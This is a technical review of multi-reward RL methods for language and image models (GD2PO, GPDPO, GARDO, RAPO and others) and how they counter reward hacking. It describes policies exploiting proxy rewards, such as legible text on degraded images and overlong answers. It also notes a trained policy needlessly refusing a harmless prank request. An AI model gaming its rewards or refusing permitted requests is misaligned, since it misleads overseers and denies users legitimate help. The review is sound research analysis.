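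Halving the weight on brevity made little difference for a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The rule gives correctness priority over brevity, a choice that can't be derived from statistics of the scores.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pull towards easy rewards as a general fault of fixed weights. Its method counters this by raising the weight of any reward that lags, fluctuates or has stopped improving. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking in this setting as a property of the combined reward rather than of any single reward.

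### From DAPO to GD2PO

GD2PO keeps GDPO's separate advantages but drops the rollouts where those advantages conflict. Liu and colleagues took the idea of filtering from *DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models on maths problems with known answers.

DAPO samples 16 responses to each problem and drops the problems where the responses are all correct or all wrong, because every advantage would be 0. Such problems become more common as the policy improves, which would leave fewer problems to learn from and make each update noisier. DAPO therefore keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results.

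Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of DAPO's changes. The developers added the changes one after another, so the gain may depend on the order. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that the extra sampling takes more computation, although in DAPO's own test the policy reached the same score sooner.

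The two filters are only loosely analogous. DAPO removes groups that would contribute nothing to the update and samples replacements, whereas GD2PO removes rollouts whose total advantage is usually not 0 and does not replace them. In the example, GD2PO's sign rule drops Q and R. Dropping R changes nothing, but dropping Q stops the update from discouraging an answer that is worse than P in both respects.

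The milder net-to-total rule also drops both, since Q's ratio is 0.20 and R's is 0. The paper reports a threshold of 0.8 for its main results with three rewards and for its helpfulness and safety results, and it also tests lower values such as 0.5. With two rewards, a rollout whose advantages have opposite signs passes a threshold of 0.5 only if one advantage is more than three times as large as the other, and a threshold of 0.8 only if it is more than nine times as large. At 0.8, the milder rule is therefore nearly as strict as the sign rule.

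GD2PO then multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of its rollouts that remain. Two of the four remain here, so the updates for P and S are halved. This scaling accounts for the extra noise when few rollouts remain, but it also gives less weight to the prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict most, which may be where a good balance matters most.

The sign rule can also override a developer's priorities. If safety counted ten times as much as helpfulness, the policy should learn to produce more answers like R. The sign rule would still drop R, because positive weights do not change the sign of an advantage. The net-to-total rule takes the weights into account, so R's ratio would rise to 0.82, enough to pass either threshold. The GD2PO experiments do not test this because all their weights are equal.

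### How much does GD2PO gain?

In the first set of experiments, policies learned to call software tools. One reward measured whether the call was correct, and another favoured longer written reasoning, up to 512 words. Some runs added a third reward for correct formatting. The table gives the percentage of correct calls on the API-Bank benchmark, as the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

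| Policy and number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO, sign rule | GD2PO, net-to-total rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 6.4 | 53.0 ± 4.0 | 52.4 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, two | 61.2 ± 1.0 | 61.6 ± 2.0 | 62.9 ± 1.6 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 55.4 ± 2.0 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 58.8 ± 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three | 47.8 ± 8.0 | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 54.5 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 2.2 |
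| Qwen2.5-3B, three | 60.4 ± 3.1 | 60.5 ± 3.1 | 60.8 ± 2.6 | 61.0 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 56.9 ± 2.0 | 60.7 ± 2.0 | 61.4 ± 1.4 | 62.8 ± 3.0 |

The net-to-total rule beats both unfiltered methods in every row, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Runs of the same method often differ by more than that, so no single row is convincing, but the lead in every row suggests a small gain.

In ablations on the 3B model with two rewards, most of the gain came from the sign rule. GDPO reached 61.6%, the sign rule alone 62.5%, and the sign rule with down-weighting 62.9%. In another test, Liu and colleagues ranked each prompt's rollouts by the net-to-total ratio and trained on only half of them. Accuracy was 61.8% with the half that had less conflict and 60.7% with the other half. The latter is within a point of training on all the rollouts, but that half probably included many rollouts with no conflict.

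The second set of experiments trained policies for helpfulness and safety on about 51,000 general instructions. The sign rule raised the average score over three test sets from GDPO's 5.76 to 5.81 for a 3B Llama model, and from 5.60 to 5.70 for a 7B Qwen model. Helpfulness and safety both rose on every test set, so the filter did not simply trade one for the other. Stricter filtering also did better. The average climbed steadily from 5.58 at a threshold of 0.2 to 5.67 at 0.8. (The paper labels this sweep as a 3B model's, but the scores at 0.8 are identical to those of the 7B model.)

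Sampling more rollouts per prompt, without dropping any, had nearly the same effect as the sign rule. With eight rollouts instead of four, GDPO's average on the 7B model was also 5.70, and adding the sign rule raised it by only 0.02. This may be because an average over four rollouts is a noisy baseline, so some of the conflicts the rule removes are due to chance in sampling.

The reward models that trained these policies also supplied the test scores, so the gains could partly be reward hacking. One of the paper's examples gives some reason for concern. When asked for pranks on a neighbour, the GD2PO policy advises against pranks altogether and suggests helping the neighbour with chores such as shovelling snow. Liu and colleagues count this as the best response because it sets the clearest boundary. A user who wanted a harmless joke would probably disagree, and the answer resembles the needless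 refusals that the HH-RLHF harmlessness model rewards.

### What do the dropped rollouts contain?

In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) logged every rollout that GD2PO's sign rule dropped while they trained Qwen3-1.7B on the tool-calling task. Of the 409,600 rollouts sampled in each run, the rule dropped 35,937 (8.8%) with two rewards and 58,689 (14.3%) with three. These shares are averages over a whole run on one task. In the GD2PO paper's plots, conflicts persisted throughout helpfulness and safety training and were more frequent with eight rollouts per prompt than with four.

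Whether the rule drops a rollout depends on which other rollouts the policy happened to sample. Q's safety score of 3 is below the group's average of 6. If P and R had each scored 2 for safety, the average would have been 2.75. Q would then have been above average on both rewards, and the rule would have kept it.

Xu and colleagues measured this effect by holding responses fixed and changing the rest of the group. When they replaced the other three responses, the decision changed in 9.2% of comparisons with two rewards and 15.9% with three. These rates are high, because if 8.8% of responses are flagged, two unrelated sets of flags would differ on only 16% of responses. The comparison is rough because the test used a checkpoint from step 50, when conflicts may have been more common than average. With 64 responses per group, replacing the others changed 5.4% of decisions with two rewards and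 6.1% with three.

GRPO's advantages also depend on the rest of the group, but the filter is a hard mask, so a small shift in the group average can determine whether a rollout is kept or dropped.

The sign rule also dropped many good responses. With two rewards, 23% of the dropped responses contained exactly the correct tool calls, and with three rewards 27% did. A correct call with unusually short reasoning has a positive advantage for correctness and a negative one for length, so the rule drops it and the policy can't learn from it.

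The main argument in the GPDPO paper relies on Pareto dominance, a standard idea from optimisation with several goals. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. P dominates Q because it is both more helpful and safer. Neither P nor R dominates the other, because P is more helpful and R is safer. Dominance depends only on the two responses being compared, so the other responses in the group don't affect it.

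With two rewards, 88.42% of the dropped responses dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other response in their group. With three rewards, the figure was 86.67%. Some of this is expected by chance, because even two unrelated rewards would put a pair of responses in the same order half the time, and each response had three others to compare with.

Many of the orderings are also weak evidence of quality. In the run with two rewards, the two responses tied on one reward in 88% of the dominance relations involving a dropped response. In more than half of all the relations, the responses were equally correct and one ranked higher only because its reasoning was longer.

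### Learning from the consistent part

GPDPO keeps the GD2PO update, including its mask, and adds a loss for every dominance relation that involves a dropped response:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(y_w)-u(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ dominates $y_l$, and $u(y)$ is the average change in the log-probability of the tokens in response $y$ since the policy sampled it. Lowering the loss makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$.

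In the mould example, the filter keeps P and S and drops Q and R. P dominates both Q and S, but the new loss uses only the pair with Q because S was not dropped. GPDPO treats P as a fixed point of comparison, since the ordinary update already covers it, and pushes down only Q. R is the safest and least helpful of the four answers, so it has no consistent ordering with any of the others and remains unused.

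The published settings make this push very weak. The loss has a weight of 0.1, $\beta$ is also 0.1, and each pair's loss is divided by the number of pairs in the batch, which averaged about 260. For a response of typical length, one pair has roughly the effect of an advantage of 0.01. By comparison, GDPO would have discouraged Q with an advantage of −0.39 before batch normalisation.

The reported gains are large for such a small change. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on API-Bank, again for policies trained on the tool-calling task.

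| Policy and number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two | 60.47 | 60.97 | 62.48 | 64.99 |
| Qwen3-4B, two | 64.82 | 65.49 | 64.66 | 66.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three | 59.80 | 61.14 | 62.48 | 63.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, three | 64.15 | 62.31 | 63.32 | 65.33 |

GPDPO scores highest in every row. But each figure comes from a single training run tested on 597 questions, and GPDPO's lead over GD2PO is only 5 to 15 questions. In the GD2PO experiments on the same benchmark, the standard deviation between runs was at least one percentage point and often three or more, so chance could explain much of the lead.

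The table is also an outside test of GD2PO, with mixed results. Filtering beat GDPO in three of the four rows, but on the 4B model it did slightly worse than plain GRPO with either set of rewards.

An ablation on the 1.7B model supports the idea that consistency matters. When Xu and colleagues ordered the pairs by total reward instead of dominance, accuracy fell to 61.81%, below GD2PO. Requiring the better response to win on every reward, with no ties, gave 63.48%. Four weights on the new loss gave between 63.15% and 64.99%, all above GD2PO. However, they compared every variant with the same GD2PO run, and if that run scored low by chance, all the variants would look better than they are.

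### Keeping pairs that have no consistent order

GPDPO learns nothing from a pair such as P and R, where each answer is better in one respect. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) finds that such pairs can be useful. Its method, OGC-DPO, asks an oracle which of two responses is better for one quality at a time. It favours questions where the expected answer differs most from the policy's current preference and where the resulting update would be unlike earlier ones for that quality.

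Conflicting pairs often meet the first condition. Suppose the oracle has a 90% chance of preferring P for helpfulness but only a 20% chance of preferring it for safety. A policy has a single preference between the two answers, so it must differ from at least one of these figures by at least 35 percentage points. When the qualities agree, a policy can match them all, and once it does, further labels add little.

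By that argument, a conflicting pair is certain to update the model, but the update may not be useful because the two labels pull in opposite directions. The experiment by Vu and colleagues is more informative. They trained three models on three datasets with 1,800 labels each, then repeated the training with other pairs in place of the conflicting ones, keeping the number of labels the same. Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings, most clearly for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Conflicting pairs had made up 50% to 60% of the selected pairs on that dataset.

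OGC-DPO also computes a separate gradient for each quality during training. It combines these gradients with a method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to find an update that improves all the qualities together. This may be why conflicting pairs helped OGC-DPO, whereas GD2PO, which adds the advantages into one number, did slightly better without conflicting rollouts. The evidence is limited because reward models supplied both the labels and the main test scores, and the reported variation is only across evaluation seeds.

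These results give little support to treating a conflict between qualities as noise. GD2PO's gains are small and might come partly from stabilising small groups, which extra rollouts also do. Learning from consistent comparisons, as GPDPO does, is easier to justify because it still lets the policy learn from an answer that is plainly worse than another. Repeated runs are still needed to confirm its advantage in practice, preferably on helpfulness and safety, where conflicts last longer than in tool calling.

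Neither method can determine whether P is better than R, because that depends on how much helpfulness a developer or user would give up for a little more safety. Lee and colleagues leave the choice to the user by training one policy to follow weights written into the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. A policy trained this way needs answers like R in its training data, because they are the right answers for some users.

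## Can disagreement decide which samples to regularise?

GD2PO and RaRE exclude rollouts that the reward models disagree on from the update. GARDO (He et al.) keeps every rollout and uses disagreement only to decide which ones the KL penalty applies to. The aim is a policy that learns as fast as it would without a penalty but does not exploit flaws in its reward.

GARDO trains image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Usually only the starting noise is random, which leaves reinforcement learning little to explore. As Liu, He and Li (2026) explain in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, solved this by adding randomness to the steps, so that GRPO has a varied group of images to compare.

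He and colleagues build on Flow-GRPO and train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 images per prompt. In one task, the proxy reward measures how closely the text in the image matches the requested text. It equals 1 minus the number of single-character corrections needed per character of requested text. If a prompt asks for a shop sign reading "GARDO" and the sign reads "GARDQ", the reward is 0.8. Nothing else in the image affects the reward, and without a penalty the generator learned to produce legible text on noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

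### The argument for a selective penalty

He and colleagues start from the policy that maximises a proxy reward $\tilde R$ under an ordinary KL penalty. For any two images $a$ and $b$, its probabilities $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are related by

$$p(a) = p(b)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\cdot e^{(\tilde R(a)-\tilde R(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two images, and the proxy scores the first 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.04$, the optimal policy produces the first image 12 times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000. This does harm only if the proxy ranks the images in the wrong order. He et al. conclude that only samples with spurious rewards need the penalty. Penalising the others slows learning and ties the policy to a reference model that is worse at the task.

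This reasoning overlooks that the KL penalty is also meant to keep the policy's outputs varied. It also requires knowing which rewards are spurious. Because the true reward is unknown, GARDO uses disagreement with other reward models to estimate this.

### Why suspiciously low scores do not matter

GARDO chooses samples with a rule called the gate, which relies on the win-rate gap. This gap is the share of the batch that an image beats under the proxy, minus the average share it beats under the auxiliary reward models. The two auxiliary models are Aesthetic, which rates visual appeal, and ImageReward, which was trained on human preferences.

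An image with perfect lettering on a smeared background might beat 90% of the batch on text but only 20% on average under the auxiliary models, for a gap of 0.7. A beautiful picture with a misspelled sign might have the opposite ranks and a gap of −0.7. A variance would flag both images because it ignores the direction of the disagreement.

The sign of the gap matters because training moves the policy towards images with high proxy scores, so the policy can learn to exploit a score that is too high. When a score is too low, the policy loses a good example but has nothing to exploit, and a KL penalty would only slow that loss because it cannot raise the score. GARDO therefore applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the largest positive gaps, or two or three in a group of 24.

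The gap can be large even when the proxy is correct. The lettering in the first image is perfect, but the auxiliary models mark it down for something the proxy doesn't measure. Here the gate mainly protects qualities missing from the reward, rather than detecting errors. That may suit this task well, because a spelling check and a model of visual appeal are unlikely to make the same errors. He and colleagues also tested GARDO on Flux.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, with the preference model HPSv2 as the proxy. A preference model is more likely than a spelling check to miss the same flaws as ImageReward.

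GARDO also adjusts the penalised share during training, raising it by a tenth when a batch's mean gap exceeds every value from the last 20 epochs and lowering it by a tenth when the mean gap falls below all of them. Without ties, win rates have the same average under every reward model, so the mean gap is always 0 unless there are ties. Ties are common on the text task because every image with perfect spelling scores 1. If the code follows the published formula, the adjustment responds to the number of ties rather than to how much the models disagree.

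### Faster learning, at some cost in quality

He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on the text task and for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The table shows the proxy score and the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training.

| Training method | Text: proxy score | Text: HPSv3 | GenEval: proxy score | GenEval: HPSv3 |
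|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| No penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Uniform penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without its diversity weighting | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

On the text task, GARDO raised the text score almost as much as training without a penalty, and its HPSv3 score stayed at the starting level. After 1,400 steps, the text score had risen to 0.96 and HPSv3 had fallen slightly to 9.51. On GenEval, GARDO reduced reward hacking but did not stop it. It matched the proxy score of unpenalised training, but HPSv3 ended 0.43 points below its starting level.

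The uniform penalty led to higher HPSv3 scores than GARDO on both tasks, so GARDO's advantage is faster learning rather than better-looking images. He and colleagues tested whether a policy under a uniform penalty could catch up with more training, using another algorithm, DiffusionNFT, on GenEval. Tripling the uniform-penalty run from 400 to 1,200 steps raised the proxy score from 0.72 to 0.90, but HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04. GARDO reached a proxy score of 0.95 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17 in 400 steps. This is the strongest result in the paper, because GARDO was ahead on both measures with the same penalty coefficient.

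A counting task shows that a uniform penalty can limit what a policy learns. The generator trained on prompts for one to nine objects and was then tested on prompts for ten. The original model drew ten objects correctly in 1% of attempts. GARDO succeeded in 38%, compared with 28% for training without a penalty and 9% for a uniform penalty at GARDO's coefficient of 0.04.

The paper counts Aesthetic and ImageReward among its "unseen" metrics, although they are the auxiliary models that determine which images GARDO penalises. The rise in GARDO's ImageReward score from 0.83 to 0.92 after text training is therefore weak evidence of better images. HPSv3 and PickScore, another preference model, are fairer tests. PickScore was 22.40 before text training, 22.41 after training with GARDO and 21.82 after training without a penalty, which supports the HPSv3 result. All four metrics are learned models,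 however, and the paper reports neither human ratings nor variation between training runs.

### How much of the gain comes from the gate?

GARDO combines the gate with two other changes. It resets the reference model to the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes 0.0001, or after 100 steps at most. It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from the vision model DINOv3.

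The formula for the second change probably shrinks nearly all rewards for diverse images, although He and colleagues describe the change as amplifying them. The paper's diversity scores imply that two images for the same prompt are typically about 0.2 apart, and an image's nearest neighbour is usually closer. Multiplying by such a distance reduces every positive advantage, most of all for near-duplicates.

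Without the diversity weighting, the gate and resets together recover 1.11 of the 1.59 HPSv3 points that unpenalised training lost on the text task, and 1.88 of the 2.97 lost on GenEval. On the text task, the diversity score fell from 21.84 before training to 21.32 with the uniform penalty and 19.89 with the gate and resets. Adding the diversity weighting raised it to 21.60, so the weighting makes up for variety that the uniform penalty would have preserved.

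Neither the main table nor the appendix has results for the gate alone. The resets could account for much of the speed, because they remove the pull towards the original model. The penalty is 0 immediately after each reset, and the new reference keeps whatever the policy has learned, including any reward hacking. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the policy drifts but not how far.

The strength of the penalty also differs. The uniform run applies a coefficient of 0.01 to every image, while GARDO applies 0.04 to about a tenth of them, an average of 0.004 per image. Some of GARDO's speed may come from this weaker penalty. A run that penalised a random 10% of images, with the same coefficient and resets, would show whether selecting images by disagreement matters. Adding resets to the uniform run would show how much the resets contribute.

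### Why not train on all three rewards?

A developer with two auxiliary reward models could also add their scores to the training reward. He et al. tried this on the text task without a KL penalty, using weights of 0.8 for the text reward and 0.1 each for Aesthetic and ImageReward. The text score rose much more slowly than with GARDO.

That comparison is incomplete, because a policy that trains on three rewards should improve more slowly on one of them. He and colleagues plot only the text reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether the policy makes better images in exchange. The weights may also be misleading. Aesthetic scores are around 5 and text scores never exceed 1, so unless the code rescales them, a weight of 0.1 could give visual appeal more influence than it seems to.

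Adding the rewards trains the policy to make images more attractive, whereas the gate only restrains it on images that score well on text and poorly on the other two. The gate is the more natural choice when the auxiliary models are good enough to flag suspicious images but not to be used as training rewards.

### Scaling the penalty with the variance

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee and colleagues avoid a hard threshold by letting the penalty grow with disagreement. For response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, their language model maximises

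$$r_i - \sigma_i^2 \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $r_i$ is the ensemble's mean reward, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance across its members and $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. Ordinary training uses the same formula with $\sigma_i^2$ set to 1.

They judge the method by its risk, the chance that training produces a policy no better than the reference. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each version, using ten reward models to compute the rewards and a larger, separate model to evaluate the policies. The variance-aware penalty lowered the risk from 29% to 5%, with no statistically significant change in average reward. With language model judges that gave score intervals, the risk fell in all six combinations of policy and judge, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in one of the weakest.

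These results do not show that the method penalised the right responses. If the variance averages more than 1, the formula also makes the penalty stronger overall. The ten reward models' scores for a typical response had a variance of about 4, mostly from harmless offsets that affect all responses to a prompt alike. For responses with a similar variance, the method would act much like an ordinary penalty four times as strong. A fair comparison would give ordinary training the same average penalty.

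Another of their experiments is ambiguous in the same way. When they narrowed a judge's scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the method's advantage in consistency shrank. They attribute this to the variances becoming more alike, but a narrower scale also makes every variance smaller, which weakens the whole penalty.

The paper's formula for the optimal policy, $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta\sigma^2)$ up to a constant factor, also needs a correction. Solving the problem with probabilities that sum to 1 gives

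$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda_x}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where $\lambda_x$ is a constant for the prompt. Without it, the result depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward scale. Take one response with reward 2 and variance 1, and another with reward 3 and variance 4. Their ratios of reward to variance are 2 and 0.75, which favours the first. Subtracting 4 from both rewards changes the ratios to −2 and −0.25, which favours the second.

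### Dividing the reward by the variance

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee and colleagues include such a constant. They also leave the KL penalty uniform and change the reward instead. Their new method, RAPO, replaces each reward with

$$S(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)}$$

where $c_x$ is the average reward for the prompt, with more weight on responses that have a low variance.

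In the earlier example with three reward models, $c_x$ is 0.39. When the scores are rescaled to the same overall size as GRPO's advantages, they are 0.07 for A, 0.66 for B, 0.92 for C and −1.65 for D. RAPO gives almost no weight to A, the contested response. It also favours C over B, although B has the higher mean score, because the models agree more closely about C. A policy trained this way may prefer a middling answer that the models agree on to a better one on which they disagree more.

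Simulations with 100 possible responses support the change of approach. When the reference policy made all the responses equally likely, scaling the KL penalty by the variance lowered the risk from 19% to 6%. When the reference policy strongly favoured a few responses, as language models do, the same scaling lowered the risk only from 41% to 37%.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a limit on policy change minimises risk when it is weighted by the reward's covariance. The proof requires that updates are very small and that errors in the reward average to zero. An error that all the reward models share breaks the second condition. They acknowledge that usable updates for a language model are far too large for the proof to apply, and that RAPO only approximates the optimal method.

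The test of RAPO used Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO. Each policy was trained on rewards from one of 20 reward models, and the variance came from the other 19. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, then evaluated the policies. The table shows the risk at different limits on the KL divergence from the reference.

| Maximum KL divergence | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
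| Ordinary PPO | 28% | 36% | 47% | 55% | 64% |
| Variance subtracted from the reward | 27% | 34% | 46% | 54% | 62% |
| RAPO | 7% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the reward made almost no difference, while dividing by the variance cut the risk to a quarter or less. The benefit was smaller for Pythia-1.4B. Its risk at the loosest limit fell from 38% to 25%, and the methods were about equal at the tighter limits.

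Policies can differ in their distance from the reference despite the limits, because Banerjee and colleagues evaluate the last saved version of each policy within the limit. A cautious policy may be well inside it. If RAPO's policies rarely moved far from the reference, that could explain its nearly constant risk. Risk also counts a tiny improvement as a success, and the table does not show how much the policies improved.

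Estimating the variance well takes several reward models. In a simulation, the risk was 3.4% without any variance information, 5.2% with a variance estimated from three models, and 2.3% with one estimated from five. On Qwen, RAPO still had the lowest risk with five models, between 14% and 22%. However, ordinary PPO's risk at the tightest limit also rose, from 28% in the 20-model experiment to 48% in the five-model one. PPO ignores the variance, so something besides the variance estimate must have differed between the two experiments.

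### Discounting uncertain values

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting (UARD) reduces the estimated value of an action when its value is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores an action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean value predicted by an ensemble, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of those predictions and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of several annotators' rewards. Here $\beta$ is a weight and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 2 and both weights to 0.5. If both standard deviations are 1, a value of 10 shrinks to 3.3, below a certain value of 4.

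The formula works as intended only for positive values. An action with a value of −6 and the same uncertainty would score −2, so uncertainty would make a bad action look better. RAPO avoids part of this problem by measuring each reward relative to the average for its prompt, but it also moves an uncertain, below-average response closer to that average.

Singha tested UARD mainly in small grid worlds, where an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal but can collect 4 points each time it visits a trap. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, UARD made 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 made by a standard DQN agent.

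The agent may have avoided the traps without learning the task. Its mean reward was 1.23, whereas walking straight to the goal would give about 8. On a 6-by-6 grid, its true return was −4.0, which is exactly the return for wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal.

The experiment also builds in the link between disagreement and bad rewards. Singha made one of the three simulated annotators five times noisier on traps than elsewhere, so annotator disagreement marked the traps. An ablation suggests that this was not the only cause of the improvement. Trap visits fell from 16.2 per episode to 9 with annotator disagreement alone, to 4 with ensemble disagreement alone, and to about 0 with both. Measuring the uncertainty without discounting for it left visits at 13.5 or more.

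## Does it help to train on the contested samples themselves?

RAPO and UARD make a policy learn less from samples on which reward models disagree. The opposite idea is that these samples are the most informative and should make up more of the training data. Without an oracle like AERO's, their labels have to come from the same reward models that disagree on them.

Contested samples are usually chosen because their labels will correct the models that disagree, as in query by committee. That reason is weaker when a fixed ensemble labels its own contested samples, because the reward models don't learn from the labels. The policy may still learn something, but reward models can also disagree about prompts that the policy already answers well.

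The labels on contested samples are also likely to be less accurate. Suppose one response is better than another by 0.5, and four reward models estimate this margin with independent errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average estimate identifies the better response 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, the models disagree much more and the average is right only 69% of the time. Shared errors would make the labels even less accurate without increasing the disagreement.

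### A protocol for selecting prompts

Afrin and Shihab designed an experiment to test whether contested prompts make better training data. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes at least two responses to every prompt, always with the same sampling settings.
2. The reward models score the responses on a calibrated scale, and each prompt receives the average variance of its responses' scores.
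3. One training run takes the prompts with the highest averages. A comparison run takes the same number of prompts at random from the same pool.
4. The ensemble's mean score decides which response in each pair is better. Both runs drop near-ties and draw more pairs until they have the same number.
5. DPO trains each policy on its pairs, and the next round starts from the new policy.

Both runs use the same labelling rule and the same amount of training, so they differ by design only in their prompts.

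The variance in step 2 can be high even when the models agree about which response is better. Suppose one model scores two responses 0.8 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.3 and 0.1. Both models score the first response 0.2 higher than the second, but the variance is 0.0625 for each response, which is higher than the average of 0.055 in the earlier example with responses A to D. Computing the variance of the margin (the difference between two responses' scores) across models, then averaging it over a prompt's pairs, would avoid this problem.

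Dropping near-ties also removes some of the most contested pairs, because opposing scores cancel in the mean. In the earlier example, A against B has the highest margin variance, but its mean margin is only −0.1. A tie limit of 0.15 would drop that pair and keep C against D, on which the models agree most. The policy may therefore train on contested prompts but few contested pairs.

### The three-seed pilot

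Afrin and Shihab ran a small version of the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained three pairs of policies for three rounds each, using a different random seed for each pair, and had a separate reward model score the results on 120 prompts. The policy trained on contested prompts scored higher in every pair, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The mean difference was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.023 to 0.069).

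Three wins out of three are weak evidence. If the choice of prompts made no difference, each result would be equally likely to favour either policy, and all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. The exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three seeds. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six. The 120 prompts do not make up for the small number of seeds, because all the scores for one policy depend on the same training run.

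The pilot does not show that the two ways of choosing prompts are equally good either. To show that, a researcher would have to first choose the smallest difference that matters, then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If a difference of 0.05 mattered, this interval would be too wide. The paper reports only the differences between policies, so it is unclear how 0.023 compares with the improvement from DPO itself.

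Even if training on contested samples clearly beat training on random prompts, there would be several possible explanations. Afrin and Shihab planned further comparisons to distinguish between them, but ran only the comparison with random prompts.

| Comparison run | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses of matching length | Contested prompts produce longer answers, or answers that reach the length limit |
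| Prompts with matching initial scores | Contested prompts are simply harder for the policy |
| Updates of matching size | Contested prompts move the policy further in each step |
| Labels from the lowest score instead of the mean | The benefit depends on how the ensemble combines its scores |

These comparisons matter because, under several of the alternative explanations, a developer could get the same benefit with a simpler method. If training on contested prompts worked no better than training on other prompts of the same length, a developer could select by length and would not need an ensemble. If the benefit came from larger updates, raising the learning rate might work equally well. The judge that scored the policies could also make the same mistakes as the training ensemble, so a higher score might not mean better answers.

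Afrin and Shihab suggest that contested prompts could still help, for example by exposing the policy to more varied styles or harder comparisons. Their theory does not predict the result in either direction. It describes which errors survive averaging, but a sample's usefulness for training also depends on the policy and how it is trained.

No published method appears to score each group with several reward models and then update the policy only on the rollouts where those models disagree. RaRE, from Liu and colleagues, does the reverse. RLER keeps minority answers but also many majority ones. *RewardUQ* evaluates uncertainty estimates without training a policy on them. Direct evidence for training on contested samples without new labels therefore comes mainly from the pilot's three pairs of runs.

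### Spread among rollouts under one scorer

More experiments support a different kind of selection, also called disagreement. It favours prompts where a single scorer gives different scores to the policy's own rollouts. The following table shows how this differs from disagreement between reward models, using two responses to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Scores from model 1 | Scores from model 2 | GRPO advantages, model 1 | GRPO advantages, model 2 |
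|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Opposite preferences | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| No difference | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The policy can learn from a prompt only if the same scorer gives different rewards to its rollouts. The third prompt, like the problems that DAPO drops, produces no update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses this reasoning to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prompts, since more varied rewards give more non-zero advantages. For example, if a policy passes a test half the time, 99% of groups of eight rollouts have mixed results. If it passes 95% of the time, only 34% do.

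Disagreement between reward models instead makes it less certain which way the update should go. For the second prompt, training on model 1 makes the first response more likely, while training on model 2 makes it less likely. A developer who looked only at model 1 could not tell the first two prompts apart. Scoring errors can also create spread, as in Pan and colleagues' example, where a repetitive answer received by far the highest score.

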